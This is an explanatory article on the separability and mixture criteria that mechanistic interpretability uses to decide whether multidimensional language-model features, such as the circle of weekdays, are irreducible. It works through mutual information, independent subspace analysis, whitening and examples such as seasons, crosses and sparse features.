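# Separability and mixture criteria for irreducible multidimensional features

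## Features, directions and the question of indivisibility

Separability and mixture criteria are two statistical conditions for deciding whether a concept that takes up several dimensions inside a neural network is one feature or several simpler ones. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does by breaking down its internal computation. The standard example of such a concept is the days of the week. In several language models, the internal states for the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle, which takes up two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) proposed the two conditions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

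### Activations and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 4,096 in Mistral 7B, an open model. Since the list has a fixed length in each model, we can treat it as a point in a space with one axis per number.

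In the simplest usage, a feature is a property of the text that has a numerical value. Examples from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) are whether a text is a question, whether its sentiment is positive and whether it is about dogs. One number may not be enough to say where a text falls on the weekday circle, so we use a broader definition, in which a feature is a function that assigns a vector of one or more numbers to each input on which it is active. "Day of the week", for example, is active only on texts that mention a day.

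How do features sit inside activations? The usual answer, the linear representation hypothesis, grew out of work on word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of their own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea a general form. Each feature i has a fixed direction Wᵢ, and when several features are active with values x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is

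x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A cheerful text about dogs thus contributes some amount of a "dog" arrow and some amount of a "cheerful" arrow. Only this last step is linear, and working out from the raw words that a text is cheerful may take any amount of nonlinear computation.

There is a good engineering reason to expect models to store features along directions. A typical layer applies a linear map and then a simple nonlinearity, so a neuron in the next layer can respond to a value stored along a direction in one step, whereas a value stored another way would take more layers to extract. Much evidence also supports this view. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the properties that researchers have recovered with linear probes (weighted sums of the activation, fitted to predict the property), and notes that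 pushing activations along the same vectors changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

A space can represent more features than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues call the use of these extra directions superposition. It causes interference, since each active feature also registers weakly as many others, but the interference is tolerable when few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues show that if at most k out of m features are active on any input, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough both to store all m features and to read them out linearly.

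### Two claims in one hypothesis

The formula above combines two ideas that Chris Olah, who helped write it, distinguished in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. One is that features are one-dimensional, so that each amounts to a single number along a single direction. The other is that features are mathematically linear, meaning that they combine by addition and that a more intense feature makes the same contribution multiplied by a larger number. Olah considers linearity much more fundamental. Most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features turn out to have several dimensions, but nonlinear representations would reopen basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights.

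A circle in a plane violates one-dimensionality and leaves linearity intact. Suppose a model represents a day at angle θ by the vector

r (cos θ · v + sin θ · w)

where v and w are perpendicular directions and r is the intensity. Other features can add their own vectors to this one. Doubling r moves the point outward along a ray from the centre, and the angle, which encodes the day, stays where it was. Nothing in Olah's notion of linearity fails.

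What fails is the attempt to get by with one direction. Put the seven days at equal steps of about 51.4 degrees, with Monday lying along v, and read off only the amount of v. Monday scores 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both score −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both score −0.90. Tilting the direction by 13 degrees towards Tuesday pulls all seven scores apart, in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. One can tell the days from one another on that scale, but it has lost the week. (Equal steps are a fair idealisation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.)

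Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the same point geometrically in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A one-dimensional feature corresponds to a line through the origin and a k-dimensional one to a k-dimensional subspace, and any invertible linear map sends a subspace to another of the same dimension. Linearity therefore gives no reason to prefer lines to higher-dimensional subspaces. Garg and colleagues divide the hypothesis differently, separating the claim that features are stored linearly from the claim that they can be read linearly. Their distinction is independent of Olah's and does not concern how many dimensions a feature has.

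Few researchers now defend the claim that every feature is a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but it bases this partly on work by Engels and co-authors, so it adds little independent support. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, treat directions as a special case of curved, low-dimensional structures. They found such structures in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, days and colours. The colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it.

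### Why a plane proves nothing

Any two one-dimensional features fill a plane when plotted against each other, so filling a plane does not make something a two-dimensional feature. For example, if we score ten thousand texts for how much they concern dogs and how cheerful they are, then plot one score against the other, we get a two-dimensional scatter, but this does not show that the model has an indivisible feature combining dogs and mood.

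A city's latitude and longitude each make sense alone, although it is natural to regard the map they form as one object. Linear probes can recover both coordinates from a language model's activations. If cities were spread evenly over a rectangular country, knowing how far north a city was would not help predict how far east it was, and one could describe the map as two separate features without losing any information.

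If a model gives each breed of dog its own direction, the plane containing the poodle and beagle directions can be broken down in another way. Most texts that mention either breed mention only one, so their points fall along the poodle line or the beagle line, with almost nothing in between. The weekday circle fits neither case. Its two coordinates constrain each other, since a point with the highest possible value on one must have zero on the other, and its points do not lie along two lines.

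Even a circle in a plot doesn't show whether a model has one two-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional ones. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) built a setting in which every feature was one-dimensional by construction. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded for each passage only which of these words occurred in it. They then trained a small network to compress the 10,000 yes-or-no values into 1,000 numbers and recover them. Each word received one direction, and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle when plotted. This happened because months close together in the year tend to turn up in the same passages, and the network saved capacity by giving them similar directions. A passage that mentions only April would then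 sit at April's place on the circle, just as it would if "month" were a single feature with an angle. This is a toy network trained on word lists, so the result shows that such a circle is possible but not whether the circles in GPT-2 or Mistral arise this way.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and proved that this kind of symmetry produces the circle of months in word embeddings. They also trace the readable latitudes and longitudes of cities to symmetry in language statistics. Since the circle and the map of cities have the same kind of origin, we cannot use their origins to determine whether they differ in divisibility.

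In 2024, Olah asked what makes something a multidimensional feature rather than a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. He tentatively suggested continuity, meaning that midnight on Tuesday, for instance, would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and co-authors instead looked for the answer in the statistics of the points.

### Describing a cloud of points

A feature cloud is the distribution of a feature's values over the inputs on which it is active, collected by running a model over a large body of text. The cloud is an evenly filled rectangle for the idealised map, a pair of lines for the two breeds, and a ring for weekdays.

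A cloud can look different depending on the axes one uses to describe it. Take a square country with evenly spread cities, and measure positions along north-east and north-west axes in place of north and east. The square now stands on one corner. A city at the extreme north-east must lie near the middle of the other axis, so the two coordinates seem to be connected, though turning the axes back by 45 degrees removes the connection. A turn of this sort, which leaves all distances and angles as they were, is a rotation. In many parts of a network the choice of axes is arbitrary in just this way. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can multiply a word embedding by an invertible matrix, multiply the weights that follow by the inverse, and have an identical model. A sensible test of divisibility therefore has to try many rotations before it declares two coordinates inseparable. (Elhage's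 matrix may also stretch and shear the space, which is more freedom than rotations allow.)

"Connected" here has a precise meaning. Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged, and mutual information measures how far they depart from that. It adds up, over all pairs of values x and y,

p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

and gives the answer in bits. Toss two fair coins separately. Each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is 0 bits. Now glue the coins together so that they always agree. Two outcomes remain, each with probability 1/2, and each contributes 1/2 × log₂ 2, for a total of 1 bit: one coin reveals everything about the other. If the coins agree nine times in ten, the figure is about 0.53 bits. Ordinary correlation would not do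 for this purpose, because the two coordinates of an evenly spaced ring have a correlation of zero even though each restricts the other severely.

Researchers use two further tools to find clouds. Principal components are orthogonal directions through a cloud, ordered by how much of its variance each one accounts for. Researchers commonly plot the first two to view a high-dimensional cloud, but these can miss the structure of interest. When Gupta and colleagues gave Llama prompts that named both a clock time and a weekday, the first component mostly tracked the time, and the ring of days lay in the second and third. Yao and colleagues note that the ordering also depends on how length is measured, so stretching the space can change it.

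A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. It computes one non-negative coefficient per dictionary element, most of them zero. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of too many elements. One dictionary that Anthropic trained resolved 13 million features. Bhalla and colleagues observe that people often use SAEs while implicitly assuming that each concept has its own independent direction. An element with a single non-negative coefficient can only produce points along one ray, so an SAE has to combine several elements to reconstruct a ring of weekdays.

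### The two conditions

Engels, Michaud, Isaac Liao, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first released *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* in May 2024. The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025 is titled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The new title is more accurate because a ring of weekdays is a counterexample to one-dimensionality but not to linearity.

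Engels and colleagues call a feature separable if some rotation splits its coordinates into two statistically independent groups, as with the evenly filled map. They call it a mixture if part of its cloud lies in a lower-dimensional flat set, such as a line, and the rest lies elsewhere, as with the poodles and the beagles. A feature is reducible if it is separable or a mixture, and irreducible otherwise. Both conditions concern only the shape of the cloud, so one can apply them without knowing what a feature means or what the model uses it for.

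## Separability: splitting a feature into independent parts

Suppose that a feature f assigns a vector of d numbers to each input on which it is active. To test whether it splits, Engels and colleagues turn the cloud of these vectors and shift it:

Rf + c = (a, b)

Here R is an orthonormal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection, and c is a fixed vector. The first k of the d new coordinates make up a, and the remaining ones make up b. The feature is separable if, for some choice of R, c and k, the joint probabilities factor:

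p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

In other words, a and b are independent. The probabilities cover only the inputs on which f is active, so texts that name no day have no bearing on whether "day of the week" is separable. The offset c has no bearing on it either, since adding a constant to a variable does not change what one can infer from it. (It appears because the mixture condition uses the same formula.)

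Real activations will hardly ever factor exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore define a separability index,

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information and the minimum runs over all the ways of turning the cloud and dividing its coordinates. A separable feature has S = 0, and S grows as even the best split leaves more dependence behind.

Either part can have more than one dimension. For example, if a ring of weekdays is copied at every height, the points form a cylinder. If the height is independent of the day, this three-dimensional feature splits into a two-dimensional ring and a one-dimensional height, and one can then test the ring by itself. A cone does not split this way, because a point's height determines its distance from the axis.

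Engels and colleagues intend the condition to exclude features that often occur together but do not describe the same thing, such as latitude and longitude, which they treat as independent.

### Gaussian clouds and rings

A Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, is always separable. Take two Gaussian variables x and y, each with variance 1, and give them a correlation of 0.8. They share about 0.74 bits of information, and their cloud is an ellipse stretched along the diagonal. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a covariance of zero, and the density is proportional to

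exp(−a²/3.6 − b²/0.4)

This is a function of a multiplied by a function of b, so the mutual information is now zero. The same method works for a Gaussian cloud in any number of dimensions. Because its covariance matrix is symmetric, there is a set of perpendicular axes along which the coordinates have zero covariance with each other, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence.

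Uncorrelated coordinates are not always independent. For example, the coordinates of points spread evenly around a ring are uncorrelated but dependent. If the ring has radius 1, each coordinate has an absolute value above 0.9 at about 28.7 per cent of the points. If the coordinates were independent, both would exceed 0.9 in absolute value at about 8.2 per cent of the points, but they never do, because their squares must add up to 1. Rotating the ring does not make the coordinates independent, because the ring looks the same from every angle.

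The mutual information between the coordinates a and b of a perfect ring is infinite, because knowing a exactly leaves only two possible values of b out of a continuous range. Any finite value for a ring of real activations therefore depends on the ring's thickness and the measurement resolution.

### Independent subspace analysis

Signal processing has long studied how to find coordinates that make variables independent. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives the usual illustration. Two loudspeakers play different pieces of music, and two microphones in different places each record a weighted sum of them. The task is to recover the music from the recordings without knowing the weights. We observe x = As, where s contains the unknown sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Independent component analysis looks for a matrix that undoes A by searching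 for independent coordinates. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the answer is unique, apart from the order, sign and scale of the sources, if at most one of them is Gaussian.

Independent component analysis assumes that every source is a single number. Independent subspace analysis extends it by splitting a random vector into groups of coordinates. The groups are independent of each other, but coordinates within a group can depend on one another to any degree. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz) gives the example of a party where several groups of people hold separate conversations. Voices within a group depend on one another, but the groups are independent. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) credits Cardoso with pioneering this extension. Cardoso called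 it multidimensional independent component analysis in 1998, but it is now better known as independent subspace analysis.

Cardoso did not establish that the split was unique, and it was unclear whether the model applied to arbitrary data. Later researchers obtained uniqueness by requiring all groups to have the same size, which is of little use when the sizes are unknown. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), Theis showed the effect of assuming the wrong sizes. Theis mixed a two-dimensional source with a one-dimensional one and made a hundred runs of three standard algorithms that look for one-dimensional sources. None ever recovered the original mixing matrix, although two grouped the coordinates correctly.

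Theis solved this by leaving the group sizes open and requiring that no group can be split further. A random vector Y is an independent component of X if some invertible matrix A gives X = A(Y, Z) with Y and Z independent. A random vector is irreducible if it contains no independent component of lower dimension. An independent subspace analysis of X is an invertible change of coordinates that turns X into independent, irreducible groups. Without the irreducibility requirement, one could always put all the coordinates into a single group.

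This is almost the separability condition of Engels and colleagues, but it allows any invertible matrix rather than only orthonormal ones. It also has no counterpart to their mixture condition, so a cloud that Theis calls irreducible may still be reducible for Engels and colleagues if it is a mixture.

Theis's main theorem is that every random vector with finite variances has such a decomposition, and that it is unique up to a few harmless changes. One may

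- reorder groups of the same dimension,
- apply any invertible change of coordinates inside a group, and
- apply any invertible change of coordinates inside the Gaussian part, if there is one.

Theis gave only a sketch of the proof. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) also gives a sketch, and its abstract describes uniqueness as a question that had been open since the method was introduced.

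By this theorem, the parts of a feature depend on its cloud, not on the algorithm used to find them. If a five-dimensional feature without a Gaussian part splits into two rings and a single number, it cannot also split into irreducible pieces of three and two dimensions. Splitting in any order gives the same final pieces. The result also holds for splits by rotation, since a rotation is an invertible matrix. For example, if cities fill a rectangular country evenly, the map separates only along the directions of the country's sides.

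Finding the split is harder in higher dimensions. A rotation in two dimensions has a single angle, which one can sweep, but there are 10 angles to choose in five dimensions and 45 in ten. Szabó and colleagues proved that when each group's data cloud has elliptical symmetry, as a uniform ring does, one can first search for one-dimensional components as if all the coordinates were independent, and then sort the results into groups.

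### Why Gaussians are special

A round Gaussian cloud separates along every pair of perpendicular axes. As Forré explains, rotating a vector of independent Gaussian variables with equal variances doesn't change its distribution, so the original directions can't be recovered from the data. Stretching the cloud removes this ambiguity only if we allow only rotations. In the example with correlation 0.8, turning the axes by 45 degrees is essentially the only rotation that works, but x and y − 0.8x are also independent, as are infinitely many other pairs. Theis therefore treats the whole Gaussian part of a vector as one block, within which the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

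Calling a Gaussian feature separable is therefore a weaker claim than calling the map of cities separable. The Gaussian cloud can be described with independent numbers, but its shape does not favour one such description over the others. If a model built the cloud from two particular features, this test could not identify them.

No other distribution behaves like this, because of a result that Darmois and Skitovich published in the 1950s. Take independent variables x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and form two weighted sums of them:

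y₁ = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

y₂ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, then every xᵢ that appears in both sums with a non-zero weight must be Gaussian.

Garrote-López and Stephenson give a proof that uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable x is the average of exp(itx), taken as a function of t. It determines the distribution completely, and for a sum of independent variables it is the product of their characteristic functions. Writing ψᵢ for the logarithm of the characteristic function of xᵢ, independence of y₁ and y₂ gives

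ψ₁(α₁s + β₁t) + … + ψₙ(αₙs + βₙt) = g(s) + h(t)

for some functions g and h. Now shift s and t slightly, in such a way that αₙs + βₙt stays the same, and subtract the old equation from the new one. The last term on the left cancels. Repeating this step removes the other terms one by one until only differences of ψ₁ are left, and two further steps remove what remains of g and h. A function whose repeated differences all vanish is a polynomial, so ψ₁ is a polynomial, and by the same argument so are the others that appear in both sums. The last step is a theorem of Marcinkiewicz from 1939: if the logarithm of a characteristic function is a polynomial, its degree is at most two, and the variable is Gaussian.

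The theorem also shows that the Gaussian is the only round cloud that splits into independent parts. If a cloud looks the same from every angle, rotating it by 45 degrees leaves it unchanged. So if its coordinates a and b are independent, the rotated coordinates, which are proportional to a + b and b − a, must be independent too. Since a and b each appear in both combinations, the theorem implies that both are Gaussian. Like a thin ring, a filled disc or a thick doughnut is therefore not separable.

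### Independent features 60 degrees apart

Does it matter that Engels and colleagues allow only rotations? Consider two independent numbers s₁ and s₂, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A model stores s₁ along one direction and s₂ along another, 60 degrees away. (The calculations for this example are our own and do not come from any of the papers.) The points fill a rhombus evenly. In Theis's sense this cloud is plainly reducible, since an invertible matrix recovers s₁ and s₂. If we turn the axes by an angle φ from the first direction, however, the coordinates are

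a = cos φ · s₁ + cos(60° − φ) · s₂

b = −sin φ · s₁ + sin(60° − φ) · s₂

Neither source is Gaussian, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem a and b can be independent only if each source is missing from one of them. This requires φ to be a multiple of 90 degrees for s₁ and to differ from 60 degrees by a multiple of 90 for s₂. No angle satisfies both, so no rotation separates the two features, even though they are independent by construction.

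We measure the remaining dependence by the mutual information between a and b. At φ = 0, the second axis is perpendicular to the first source, so b contains only s₂, while a = s₁ + s₂/2. If we know s₂, a is uniform over an interval of length 2 and has an entropy of ln 2 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If we do not know s₂, a has a trapezoidal density and an entropy of ln 2 + 1/4 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.25 nats or 0.36 bits. Other angles give between 0.36 and 0.49 bits, and the minimum occurs whenever one axis is perpendicular to a source direction, so S = 0.36 bits.

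It is hard to say whether this is high or low. Engels and colleagues describe a minimum of about 0.37 bits as "medium" for one of their synthetic clouds, but for two others they take values below 0.5 bits as a sign of likely separability. By the 0.5-bit standard, the rhombus would count as separable, as would any other rhombus with evenly spread sources. If we place the axes along its diagonals, a is proportional to s₁ + s₂ and b to s₂ − s₁, and the mutual information between them is 0.44 bits whatever the angle between the sources.

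Non-perpendicular directions raise the index much more if the features are yes-or-no properties. Let s₁ and s₂ be fair coins with values −1 and 1, with their directions again 60 degrees apart, so that the cloud consists of the four corners of the rhombus. If the second axis is perpendicular to the first source's direction, b determines the value of one coin and a determines the values of both, so a and b share 1 bit. They also share 1 bit when the axes lie along the diagonals, and 2 bits at most other angles. Two independent coins thus have S = 1 bit when their directions are 60 degrees apart and S = 0 when they are perpendicular. In real data the points at each corner would have some spread, and S would change gradually between these values.

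One argument for using rotations is that, in the version of superposition that Engels and colleagues propose, separate features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a pair at 60 degrees would be unusual. Another is that such features interfere, because projecting the activation onto the first direction gives s₁ + s₂/2 instead of s₁. But a later layer could avoid this by reading along the direction perpendicular to the second feature, which gives s₁ alone at 87 per cent of its strength.

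The arguments for allowing any invertible matrix seem stronger. The change of embedding that Elhage and colleagues described can turn a square cloud into a rhombus. This would raise S for the two coins from 0 to 1 bit without changing what the model computes. Oblique pairs also may not be rare among the clouds that Engels and colleagues test. They find candidates by grouping SAE dictionary elements that point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, and two elements 60 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

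### Whitening as a repair

Whitening the cloud first is a standard way to allow for oblique directions while searching only over rotations. Whitening moves the cloud's centre to zero and rescales it along its principal components until the variance is 1 in every direction. For example, the rhombus is √3 times as long along one diagonal as along the other, and its standard deviations along the diagonals have the same ratio. Dividing by these standard deviations makes the diagonals equal, so the rhombus becomes a square. A rotation can then line up the square's sides with the axes, which reduces the mutual information to zero.

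In general, whitening removes all the stretching and shearing in a linear mixture of independent sources, leaving only a rotation or reflection to find. Suppose that f = As, where the sources are independent and each has variance 1. Whitening multiplies f by a matrix Z that makes the covariance matrix of the result, (ZA)(ZA)ᵀ, equal to the identity. A square matrix whose product with its own transpose is the identity is orthonormal, so ZA is a rotation or reflection. Szabó and colleagues can therefore state independent subspace analysis as the search for the orthonormal matrix that minimises the mutual information between groups. Apart from the fixed group sizes, this is the formula for the separability index applied to whitened data.

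Before computing the index, Engels and colleagues subtract the mean and divide all coordinates by the same number, which changes the cloud's size but not its shape. They do not whiten the cloud, so a low index is easier to interpret than a high one. If a rotation separates the cloud, the parts are independent, and they remain so after whitening. A high index can mean either that the feature does not split or that its independent parts lie along directions that are not perpendicular, and one has to whiten the cloud to find out which.

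The main drawback of whitening is that it can amplify noise. If a cloud has a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another, whitening makes the second direction ten times larger relative to the first. When the small variance is only measurement error or a trace of some unrelated feature, whitening turns a cloud that was very nearly a line into a full two-dimensional one. The dependence that the index then measures may have little to do with the feature. Whitening also discards the relative sizes of the parts and the original angles between them, which may matter to the network because they determine how much features interfere. If the cloud has no variance in some direction, whitening is impossible until that direction is dropped.

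Reporting S both with and without whitening would be sensible. If the two values agree, the choice of rotations makes no difference. If S is high before whitening and close to zero afterwards, the feature has independent parts that are not perpendicular, and calling it irreducible would be misleading.

### Four seasons on a circle

A feature arranged in a circle can still be separable, even with perpendicular directions. Suppose a model places winter, spring, summer and autumn, in that order, at equal steps around a circle, so that they form the corners of a square, and suppose texts mention each season equally often. (These calculations are also our own.)

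Put winter and summer at the two ends of the first axis, and spring and autumn at the two ends of the second. Each coordinate is then 1, 0 or −1, and the two share 1 bit. If a is 1 or −1, for example, b must be 0. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and rescale, so that the corners have coordinates of 1 or −1:

| Season | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 1 |
| Spring | −1 | 1 |
| Summer | −1 | −1 |
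| Autumn | 1 | −1 |

Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, so the two coordinates are independent and S = 0. One coordinate separates autumn and winter from spring and summer, and the other separates winter and spring from summer and autumn. At any angle other than these two and their repeats around the circle, each coordinate alone identifies the season, and the mutual information is 2 bits.

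The two coordinates together still preserve the cyclic order. Moving to the next season always changes exactly one of them, including the step from autumn back to winter, an arrangement engineers call a Gray code. Neither coordinate contains the order by itself, so computing the next season requires both. The new a is the old b with its sign reversed, and the new b is the old a. A computation may therefore need to use two parts together even when they are statistically independent.

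A square splits into independent parts because its corners are all the combinations of two values on one axis with two values on the other. Other numbers of points do not split like this. Seven equally frequent points at equal steps, like idealised weekdays, have S = 1.95 bits, and twelve, like idealised months, have S = 1.58 bits. The best arrangement for seven points places one day on an axis, so that the other six share values in pairs on that coordinate, but the other coordinate still identifies the day completely.

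The result for the seasons also depends on how often each one occurs. The two coordinates are exactly independent only if the probability of winter times that of summer equals the probability of spring times that of autumn. With the four points in the same positions, S would rise to 0.02 bits if texts mentioned summer twice as often as each of the other seasons.

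## Mixtures: splitting a feature into disjoint pieces

The separability condition does not detect features that exclude each other, such as the poodle and beagle directions, because their coordinates depend strongly on each other. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) added a mixture condition for these cases in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, the first version of their paper.

The condition uses the same change of coordinates as before, Rf + c = (a, b). A feature is a mixture if, for some choice of R, c and k,

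p(a, b) = w · p₁(a, b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b)

p₁(a, b) = p₁(a) δ(b)

where w lies strictly between 0 and 1, and p₁ and p₂ have disjoint supports. A share w of the cloud thus follows the distribution p₁, and the rest follows p₂.

The symbol δ stands for the Dirac delta function, an idealised spike that is zero everywhere except at zero and has a total area of 1. One can picture it as the limit of ever narrower and taller bell curves. Multiplying p₁(a) by δ(b) puts every point of that piece at b = 0 and leaves a free to vary. In a plane, the points with b = 0 form a line. The offset c made no difference to separability, but it matters here because without it the line would have to pass through the origin.

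The support of a distribution is roughly the region where its points can fall. Here, the supports of p₁ and p₂ are disjoint if we can divide the space into two regions, one containing all the probability of p₁ and the other all the probability of p₂. The supports may still touch. For example, a poodle line and a beagle line that cross at the origin count as disjoint as long as neither has positive probability at that point.

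For a feature in a plane, all of this comes down to whether some straight line holds a positive share of the cloud. If one does, we can let p₁ describe the points on the line and p₂ the points off it, and their supports are automatically disjoint. (If the line holds the whole cloud, the feature is separable anyway, since b never changes and a constant is independent of everything.)

In three dimensions, the flat piece can be a line or a plane. Suppose a feature represents a weekday on some inputs, as a point on a ring in the horizontal plane, and a temperature on others, as a point on the vertical axis. The horizontal plane contains all the weekdays and almost none of the temperatures, so the feature is a mixture. One can then test the ring by itself.

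Limiting the allowed transformations to rotations and shifts doesn't affect this condition. Stretching or shearing a plane keeps straight lines straight and the same points on them, so a mixture remains a mixture with the same w. Two breeds whose directions are 60 degrees apart are therefore as easy to split as two perpendicular ones, unlike the two coins in the separability test.

### Two wordings of the condition

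In the later version of the paper, Engels and colleagues wrote the formula with the same letter throughout:

p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b)

Taken literally, this is a different condition. Subtracting (1 − w) p(a, b) from both sides and dividing by w leaves p(a, b) = p(a) δ(b), so the whole cloud lies in the flat set. Every such feature is already separable, so the mixture condition would add nothing. The accompanying text rules out this reading because it describes a mixture as "a sum of disjoint distributions, one of which is lower dimensional". So p must stand for three different distributions, as the subscripts in the first version show.

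Engels and colleagues also describe disjoint support as equivalent to a and b never being active at the same time. This is true of poodles and beagles but not of all mixtures, because the formula requires only p₁ to be flat. For example, if 30 per cent of the points lie on a line segment and the other 70 per cent fill a disc some distance away, the feature is a mixture, but a and b are both non-zero almost everywhere in the disc.

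The example from natural language changed as well, from the language of the current token to the breed of a dog. Usually only one language or breed applies, but "hotel" is a word in English, Spanish and Dutch, and a text can compare a poodle with a beagle.

### One-hot codes, crosses and discs

A one-hot code represents n alternatives by n numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. For three breeds of dog, the codes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The three numbers add up to 1, so the points lie in a plane, where they form an equilateral triangle. A line through two corners misses the third. If the breeds are equally common, this line contains two thirds of the data, and the feature is a mixture. The separability test does not split the triangle, because even at the best angle, one coordinate identifies the breed completely and the other distinguishes one breed from the remaining two,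 which gives S = 0.92 bits.

In practice, a feature's strength can vary, since one text may mention poodles in passing and another may discuss nothing else. Each corner then stretches into a line segment. The simplest idealisation is a cross, with half the points spread evenly from −1 to 1 along the horizontal axis and half along the vertical axis. If a is not zero, b must be zero, and vice versa, so the two coordinates share exactly 1 bit. Rotating the axes makes the mutual information infinite, as it is for a perfect ring, because a value of a then leaves at most two possible values of b. The separability index of the cross is therefore 1 bit, while Engels and colleagues consider a cloud likely to be separable only below 0.5 bits. The cross does meet the mixture condition, because half its points lie on the horizontal line.

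*Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of online reading notes, describes an uneven cross in which 60 per cent of the tokens lie mostly along one direction and 40 per cent along another. The notes explain the condition by pointing out that, on the 60 per cent, the feature barely uses the second direction, so it is hardly two-dimensional there.

If points are spread evenly over a filled disc, the probability of any region is proportional to its area, so any line has probability zero. The disc is therefore not a mixture, and since it is not separable either, it is irreducible. The same is true of a perfect ring, which a line meets in at most two points. Olah, writing for Anthropic, suggested that a multidimensional feature can be seen as a collection of rays, each acting as a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. The two arms of a cross are clearly better candidates for features than other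 directions, but all rays of a disc or ring are equally good candidates.

Engels and colleagues motivate the condition by saying that an irreducible feature should "fill" its plane. They argue that if probability is concentrated in part of the plane, that part probably belongs to a lower-dimensional feature. The formal condition is much weaker. A ring leaves almost all of its plane empty and meets the condition only because no part of it is straight. The outline of a regular polygon with 100 sides looks like a ring, but each side is straight and holds 1 per cent of the outline, so the polygon is a mixture.

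Neither condition implies the other:

| Cloud | Separable | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Filled square | Yes | No |
| Cross | No | Yes |
| Four corners of a square | Yes | Yes |
| Filled disc | No | No |

The square and the cross both consist of two one-dimensional features. In the square, both features are always active and their values are independent, while in the cross exactly one is active at a time. Testing only for separability or only for a mixture would misclassify one of them as irreducible.

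### Independent features that are rarely active

Most pairs of features in a language model probably fall between these extremes, independent but rarely active together. Researchers commonly assume that features are sparse. For example, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models activations as sums of features that are each active on only a small fraction of the data.

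Suppose two independent features are each active on 1 per cent of inputs, with strengths that vary continuously and independently. Out of a million inputs, 9,900 activate only the first feature, 9,900 activate only the second, 100 activate both and 980,100 activate neither. The second feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs whether or not the first is.

If we treat the pair as a single two-dimensional feature, its cloud contains only the 19,900 inputs on which at least one of the two is active. The second feature is active on about half of these, but on only 1 per cent of those that activate the first. Leaving out the inputs with neither feature makes two independent features seem to exclude each other. This effect is called Berkson's paradox. It can also make talent and good looks seem to conflict among celebrities, if people need at least one of the two to become famous.

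The mutual information between whether one feature is on and whether the other is on is now about 0.96 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two binary variables. The features' strengths are independent of each other, so they add nothing to this figure, and rotating the axes only increases it, as with the cross. The separability test alone would therefore classify the pair as inseparable, even though the features are independent by construction.

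The mixture condition catches the pair easily. Of the 19,900 points, 9,900 lie on each axis, which is 49.7 per cent, and only 0.5 per cent lie off both. More generally, if each feature is active on a fraction q of inputs, each axis holds a share (1 − q)/(2 − q) of the cloud:

| Inputs on which each feature is active | Share of cloud on each axis | Share off both axes | Information shared by on/off patterns |
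|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 0.5% | 0.96 bits |
| 10% | 47.4% | 5.3% | 0.75 bits |
| 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.25 bits |
| 90% | 9.1% | 81.8% | 0.01 bits |

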